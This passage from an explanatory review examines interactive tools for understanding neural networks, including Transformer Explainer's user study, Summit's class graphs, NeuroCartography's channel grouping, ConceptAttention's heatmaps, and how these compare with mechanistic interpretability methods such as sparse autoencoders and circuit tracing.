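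Transformer Explainer users answered 73.3% of the quiz questions correctly, or about five out of seven. The paper's text gives no effect sizes, but by a rough calculation, p = 0.021 with groups of 30 would correspond to a gap of 10 to 15 percentage points, or about one question. That is a useful but modest gain from one session.

The result is also fairly fragile. Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which detect only an advantage in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values. The quiz results would then be at 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and both results for overall experience would be above it.

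The advantage varied by topic. The tool's users scored significantly higher than the video group on the overall architecture, and significantly higher than the blog group on how temperature and top-k affect the output. On attention, which many learners find hardest, their lead over both groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). They had no significant advantage on the questions about tokens and embeddings, the MLP, or how the model generates text. Scores were comparatively low on the MLP, the only topic without interactive features of its own, and Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction helps people learn. But the MLP may also be hard to understand, and the tool differed from the blog and the video in other ways, including its guided tour.

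People who watched the video rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored lower on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to not remembering the details. The video left these viewers overconfident, like the data scientists who trusted charts they had misread. Trying things out in the tool may help, because learners who predict what a slider will do find out immediately if they were wrong.

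Three machine learning instructors, two of them coauthors of the paper, helped choose the learning objectives and review the quiz. The people who built the tool therefore helped decide what counted as understanding, although the quiz covered only ideas found in all three materials. Participants took the quiz online right after studying. One said the visuals were "useful in aiding comprehension while I was doing the quiz", which could mean that the participant remembered them or still had the page open. The study didn't measure whether people remembered the material weeks later or could apply it to another model.

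### How many people it reaches, and which people

A shorter *Transformer Explainer* paper by Cho and colleagues (2025) reported 125,000 users. Their 2026 paper reported more than 490,000, from over 200 countries. By March 31, 2026, the total had passed 563,000, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math Than Human* (2026). University courses have adopted the page, and volunteers have translated it.

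These figures show a large demand for explanations of language models, but visits don't measure learning. GAN Lab's logs covered only visitors who clicked on something, and four out of five of them stopped before their 25th click. The participants in the Transformer Explainer study were paid, and the analysis excluded those who spent five minutes or less on their material. A typical visitor who arrives from a social media link may learn much less.

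In *AnimatedLLM*, Kasner and Dušek (2026) present a rival web page and argue that Transformer Explainer and similar tools "target researchers or more knowledgeable audiences". The 90-person study is evidence against this, at least as a general claim, because its participants said they knew little about generative AI and many worked in fields such as health care. Kasner and Dušek cite only the shorter 2025 paper, which came out before the study.

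But the participants weren't typical of the public either. More than half had a bachelor's or master's degree, 30% had a background in computer science or information technology, and all had said they wanted to learn the subject. Even so, Transformer Explainer scored only 3.07 out of 5 for clarity, though that was the highest score of the three materials. It therefore seems to suit motivated beginners, but there is little evidence about people with less education or interest.

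AnimatedLLM is simpler than Transformer Explainer because it leaves out the matrix arithmetic. It also shows how a model trains, which Transformer Explainer doesn't, but users have to choose from prepared prompts instead of typing their own. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions at outreach events for high school students and report generally positive feedback. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, so it isn't clear that AnimatedLLM suits lay users better.

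### What GPT-2 can stand for in 2026

Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 because it is well known, runs fast in a browser and resembles later models in its architecture. The basic outline still applies, and AnimatedLLM uses the same scheme of tokens, embeddings, attention and next-token probabilities for GPT-2 and for much newer open models such as Olmo 3 and Qwen 3. The details have changed more. For example, many recent models replace each MLP with a set of "experts", only a few of which process any given token. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so outsiders can't check exactly how similar it is to GPT-2.

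GPT-2 is a poor guide to what current models can do. The version on the page has about 124 million parameters, while the largest open models have around a trillion. It also learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a question by adding another question. Developers now train their models further to follow instructions, work through problems at length and use tools such as web search. This training changes which tokens get high probabilities, but the final step of picking one looks much the same. The diagram is correct, but a visitor who watches GPT-2 ramble could wrongly conclude that language models can't reason.

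### Whether showing the arithmetic changes how people see AI

The team hopes the page will also change people's attitudes toward AI. Alex Karpekov, one of its developers, told Georgia Tech that AI tools should not be "misinterpreted as human-like or seen as sentient". Cho mentioned teenagers who had made poor decisions after conversations with language models. She thinks people will be less inclined to treat a model's output as absolute once they know that the model predicts a probability distribution.

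Transformer Explainer can correct some misconceptions. A user who moves the temperature slider can see that it changes a list of probabilities and doesn't make the model creative. The ranked list also shows that the model could easily have produced a different word, which supports Cho's advice not to treat an answer as final. The correction doesn't always work, since one participant who had used the page praised the chance to see how the settings affect "how much creativity I want it to have". The quiz had no questions about whether people saw the model as human-like or sentient, so the team's larger hope is still untested.

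The step from "it is arithmetic" to "it is not sentient" also depends on the premise that no arithmetic process could have experiences. Some philosophers accept that premise. Others think sentience depends on how a system is organized, whatever it is made of, and would point out that a brain also looks like a mass of simple operations from close up. Transformer Explainer can't settle this dispute, because its diagram would look the same whichever side was right. It does give people a reason not to rely on what a chatbot says about its own feelings. A sentence such as "I feel lonely" comes out of the same sampling process as any other, and a different prompt or random draw might have produced the opposite.

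Knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't explain what it has learned in order to predict well. A model might only need a stored fact to continue "The capital of France is", but it might have to carry out a long calculation to continue one correctly. Transformer Explainer would draw the same streams and grids in both cases. Telling them apart takes tools for experts, such as Anthropic's circuit tracing, which follow how components inside a trained model combine to produce a particular output.

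## Mapping the concepts inside a network, and mechanistic interpretability

Circuit tracing is an example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations a trained network carries out. Researchers in this field look for features, the patterns a network represents internally, and for circuits. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Chau's lab, describes a circuit as a graph whose nodes are important components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. To test whether a component matters, researchers can switch it off or use activation patching, which replaces its activation with one from a different input. If the output changes, the component helped produce the original output.

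Chau's lab also maps what neural networks, mainly image networks, have learned. It makes these maps mostly by observing a network as it processes many images, and seldom by intervening in it. A map could therefore accurately show what is active inside a network and still be wrong about how the network reaches its answers.

### How Summit draws a graph for a class

The CNN Explainer user whose photo came out as "espresso" couldn't see what each channel had learned to detect. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, address that problem for InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They explain whole classes, because people who study one image at a time can easily miss what the images have in common. Summit builds a graph for each class in four steps:

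1. **Summarize the activations.** The program runs every image of the class through the network and notes each channel's highest value anywhere in the image. For each image and layer, it lists the strongest channels until they make up 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how many images put each channel on the list.
2. **Estimate which channels feed which.** Each channel's map is a sum of contributions from the channels in the previous layer. The program takes the highest value in each contribution as its influence. For every channel and image, it records the five most influential inputs, and again it counts across images.
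3. **Combine the counts.** Channels become nodes, and the influence counts become the weights of the edges. Personalized PageRank, a variant of the method Google first used to rank web pages, scores each node by both its activation count and its connections.
4. **Prune the graph.** In each layer, the program keeps the highest-scoring channels until they make up 7.5% of the layer's total score.

The influence in the second step is:

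influence(i, j) = max(Xᵢ * Kᵢⱼ)

Here Xᵢ is the map of the earlier channel i, Kᵢⱼ is the part of channel j's filter that applies to that map, and * means sliding the filter across the map.

Suppose a tiny network has three channels in one layer (fingers, scales and waves) and two in the next (held fish and boat), and each outputs a single number instead of a map. Held fish is 0.8 × fingers + 0.5 × scales + 0.1 × waves, and boat is 0.1 × scales + 0.6 × waves. Three photos of the same kind of fish produce these activations:

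| Photo | Fingers | Scales | Waves | Held fish | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

If the program lists the two strongest first-layer channels and the strongest second-layer channel for each photo, the scales channel is listed for three photos, fingers and held fish for two each, and waves and boat for one each. In photo A, fingers contributes 4.0 to held fish, scales 2.0 and waves 0.1. Fingers is also the top contributor in photo B, while scales is the top contributor in photo C. Dropping the channels listed only once leaves a graph in which fingers and scales feed held fish. The line from fingers is thicker because fingers is the top contributor in two photos and scales in only one.

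The graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, has no detectors for fish or water in its earliest layer but many for fingers, hands and people. Detectors for fish bodies and scales first appear in the sixth of the nine main layers. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photos and found that most show a person holding the fish. For comparison, they chose the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. The lionfish graph has no people detectors and consists largely of textures such as stripes and quills.

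A developer could act on this finding by adding photos of tench that nobody is holding. But the graph doesn't show that the network would fail on such photos, and Hohman and colleagues don't report trying any. They also didn't run a user study.

### Grouping channels that detect the same thing

Several channels in a network often detect nearly the same pattern, so a graph of single channels can show one concept many times. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups channels in the same layer that respond to the same parts of the same images.

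The program first finds the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that activate each channel most. It measures the similarity of two channels by how far these sets overlap:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The numerator is the number of images in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one. If two channels share 100 images and their sets together contain 300 different images, J is 0.33.

Comparing every pair of channels would take too long. NeuroCartography instead uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar items into the same bucket without comparing them directly. The program puts all the images in a random order and labels each channel with the position of the earliest image in its set. The probability that two channels get the same label is exactly J. The program repeats this with thousands of random orders, divides the labels into b bands of r labels each, and groups two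 channels if all their labels match in at least one band. The probability of that is:

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With the settings Park and colleagues chose, r = 3 and b = 2,000, two channels with a similarity of only 0.1 match about 86% of the time. This is therefore a rough first sort, and it might group a channel for cars with one for roads because cars and roads appear in the same photos.

A second stage separates them by comparing where in the image they respond. It marks the positions where each channel's activation is above zero and applies the same overlap formula to the marked areas, with r = 15 and b = 20. On any one image, channels with an overlap of 0.9 match 99% of the time, and those with an overlap of 0.5 almost never match. But the program checks up to 100 images per group and joins two channels if they match on any of them.

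To find out whether the groups make sense to people, Park and colleagues recruited 244 crowd workers, who made 3,374 judgments. Each question showed image patches for six channels. Usually five came from one group and the sixth from elsewhere in the network, but in some questions all six were random. Workers had to select the channels that belonged together, if any did, and describe what those channels had in common.

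Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for NeuroCartography's groups, 6.1% for groups the researchers had picked by hand, and 30.6% for the random sets. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a true member gets more votes than an intruder, was 0.91 for NeuroCartography and 0.97 for the hand-picked groups. Guessing would give 0.5. Different workers also used similar words to describe the same group.

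This is better evidence than the lab has for most of its tools, because it includes a baseline and counts mistakes. It shows that people find the automatic groups almost as coherent as hand-picked ones, but not that the network uses the members of a group in the same way. Park and colleagues suggest removing channels and tracking the network's accuracy to test whether a group's members are redundant. The result for random sets is also a warning, since people found patterns in nearly a third of cases where there were none.

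### Locating a named concept in an image

Users of Summit and NeuroCartography start from a channel and work out what it detects. ConceptAttention instead starts from a word and shows where in an image the network represents it.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) applies to image generators such as Flux, which gradually turn random noise into a picture that fits the user's prompt. Flux is a diffusion transformer, and its image patches and prompt tokens draw information from one another through attention, much as tokens do in GPT-2. ConceptAttention adds a list of concepts that the user chooses, such as "dragon" and "sky". The network processes these concepts with the same weights it uses for the prompt, and they draw information from the image and from one another. The image and the prompt draw nothing from the concepts, so the picture doesn't change.

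In each layer, attention produces an output vector, a list of numbers, for every patch and every concept. ConceptAttention compares them as follows:

share(patch, concept) = softmax(o_patch · o_concept)

The o's are the output vectors. They are multiplied the same way GPT-2 multiplies queries and keys, and softmax then turns the scores into shares across the listed concepts. If a patch scores 3 for "cat", 1 for "grass" and 0 for "sky", its shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Averaging the shares over several layers gives a heatmap for each concept.

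Helbling and colleagues tested the heatmaps on real photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They added noise to each photo, ran it through Flux and turned the heatmap into a predicted outline. The scores below measure how well the predictions match the human outlines. Each score is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, averaged and given as a percentage.

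| Method | ImageNet photos, one object | PascalVOC photos, one class | PascalVOC photos, one or more classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Flux's raw attention weights | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM, on an older image generator | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan, on a model that matches images with text | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| DINO, an image model that takes no text | 69.4 | 64.3 | Not applicable |

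ConceptAttention beat DINO narrowly on the ImageNet photos and by a wide margin on PascalVOC. The comparison with raw attention weights is the most informative because both methods use the same network. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on these weights to explain image generators, but the attention outputs that ConceptAttention uses locate objects much better.

In the one-object tests, Helbling and colleagues assumed that the object's name was known. The scores therefore measure whether the heatmap locates a dog that is in the image, not whether it shows when a dog is absent. Softmax also splits each patch entirely among the listed concepts, so if the list contains only "dragon" and "sky", the method will probably label a lizard as a dragon.

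The results show that Flux's internal outputs contain enough information to locate a dog, but not that Flux uses this information when it draws the dog. To test that, someone would have to change the outputs during generation and see whether the dog moves or disappears.

### How the two approaches differ

| | The lab's maps | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Channels, groups of channels or image patches, matched to concepts | Features, and the circuits that connect them |
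| Causal evidence | Little, mostly activations and estimated influence | Interventions on activations or components |
| Scale | Whole classes and datasets | Often a single task or prompt, sometimes in very large models |
| Audience | Developers and researchers, with public web demos | Mostly specialists |

Hohman and colleagues call their diagrams attribution graphs, as do Anthropic's researchers, and the shared name can hide these differences. Summit's graph sums up more than a thousand photos of a class, while Anthropic's follows a language model's response to one prompt. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas on the path to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had worked out the state on the way to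 the answer.

Mechanistic interpretability has so far gained this stronger evidence by giving up breadth. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that circuit analysis of language models was still at an early stage, that most of it covered simple grammatical or arithmetic tasks, and that very little addressed real safety problems. *NDIF*, a 2026 abstract, adds that most studies of neural networks' internals still use small models because of computing costs, so the workings of the most capable models remain largely unexplored.

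Summit's breadth is also limited. Hohman and colleagues processed all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, but the InceptionV1 layers they mapped have only a few thousand channels. Anyone can open Summit or NeuroCartography in a browser, though both tools mainly suit people who already know what a channel is. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which presents a rival tool for non-experts, describes NeuroCartography as potentially useful to model developers for debugging.

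### Channels with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so a channel whose node shows a picture of a dog's face often detects other things too. Park and colleagues mention a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the graph for a class of car, its node could show a picture of a cat.

Summit gives users some protection against mislabeling a channel that responds to several concepts. Hovering over a channel shows ten image patches that activate it strongly, along with several synthetic images optimized to do the same. A user who sees both cats and cars there can tell that no single label fits.

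NeuroCartography also helps by grouping channels that respond to the same concept. If five channels all respond to dog faces, and some of them also respond to other things, dog faces are what they have in common, so a label for the group is more reliable than a label for any one channel. But Park and colleagues concede that their program can't split a polysemantic channel and assign each of its meanings to the right group.

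Mechanistic interpretability researchers have a more direct method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the list of original activations, z is the longer list of features, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from z. The W's and b's are learned weights and constants, and f is an activation function. Training rewards an accurate x̂ and a z that is mostly zeros. Researchers have expanded lists of 2,304 activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, into 16,384 features. Ideally, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars becomes two features, one for each. But a feature that looks clear to a person may differ from what the model uses, so it needs testing too.

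### Influence without proof of cause

Summit's counts show that the feature for hands holding fish is often strongly active for tench photos, and that hand detectors contribute a lot to that feature. Hohman and colleagues write that the tench prediction "is dependent on" the feature, but the counts don't show that the network would stop recognizing tench without it.

The tiny network above illustrates the gap. Fingers is the biggest contributor to held fish in photo A, and the line between them is the thickest in the graph. If someone sets fingers to zero, held fish falls from 6.1 to 2.1, which is still well above boat, at 1.0. If the network bases its answer on the stronger of the two, the answer stays the same.

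Hohman and colleagues also found that a channel can be highly active without being important. Five channels in InceptionV1 were highly active whatever the image, including one that responded to the picture's frame. They had looked important for many classes, so the team removed them and recomputed all the graphs. The team spotted these channels because they were active for everything. An equally irrelevant channel that was active only for tench would be much harder to notice.

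Summit's edges are more than correlations, because the program computes them from the network's own weights to measure how much one channel adds to the next. Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't agree on the best way to compute attribution, and say that Summit could use a better measure if one appeared.

NeuroCartography goes further with Concept Cascade, a feature that does intervene in the network. When the user clicks on a group, the program sets all its activations to 1 and passes them forward through the network without an input image. Activating a "dog face" group, for example, triggers later groups for furry dog faces and for particular breeds. This shows what the connections can do, but uniform activations without an image are very unlike anything the network processes in normal use. The feature also doesn't show whether the group is necessary for recognizing a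 dog.

The better argument for these maps is that they help researchers choose what to intervene on. InceptionV1 has thousands of channels, and few people would have thought to test the finger channels to understand how it recognizes a fish. That idea came from the tench graph, and the training photos made it more plausible. Silencing the hand channels on a set of tench photos would be a quick test. The maps are a good source of hypotheses about how a network computes, but researchers need interventions to confirm those hypotheses.

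### Where the approaches meet

*Interpretation Meets Safety* brings the lab closer to mechanistic interpretability. Lee and colleagues cover nearly 70 works on language models and sort the methods by whether they trace unsafe output to the training data, the words of the prompt, the model's internals, or the model's own explanation of its answer. They link each method to ways of making the model safer and to tools that help people apply it. For example, a sparse autoencoder might reveal a feature linked to harmful answers. A developer could suppress that feature, and a visual tool could display the texts that activate it.

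The survey names five gaps:

- Attackers can use interpretation methods to find a model's weak points.
- Researchers don't agree on what makes an interpretation faithful or understandable, or on how to measure either.
- Few people have used the tracing of outputs to training data to make models safer.
- Little research addresses how to present interpretations to people who make safety decisions.
- Most work concerns false statements, harmful content, bias and privacy, and neglects risks such as insecure code.

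The gap in presentation is closest to the lab's expertise. The gap in evaluation affects the lab's own maps as much as anyone else's. Lee and colleagues note that even people's ratings of an interpretation depend on how it is displayed.

Chau's seat on the advisory board of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) also links him to the field. According to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, the project has a $9 million NSF grant and lets researchers run experiments on large open models from a laptop. They write code that reads or changes a model's internal calculations while it runs, and send that code to shared computers. Interventions require this kind of access, which few university groups can afford on their own. Chau's seat isn't evidence that his lab has done such experiments, though.

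Researchers elsewhere have already combined visual exploration with causal tests. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a tool from Zhejiang University, helps specialists search the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. The user enters a concept, sees which of the model's 26 layers have features that match it best, and explores those features on a map. The user can then type new sentences to check that a feature responds as expected, and finally turn the feature up or down to see how the model's output changes. Li and colleagues include the output test because a correlation between a feature and a concept doesn't guarantee a causal link. A similar control in Summit would let users turn off the hand detectors and see how this affects the score for tench.
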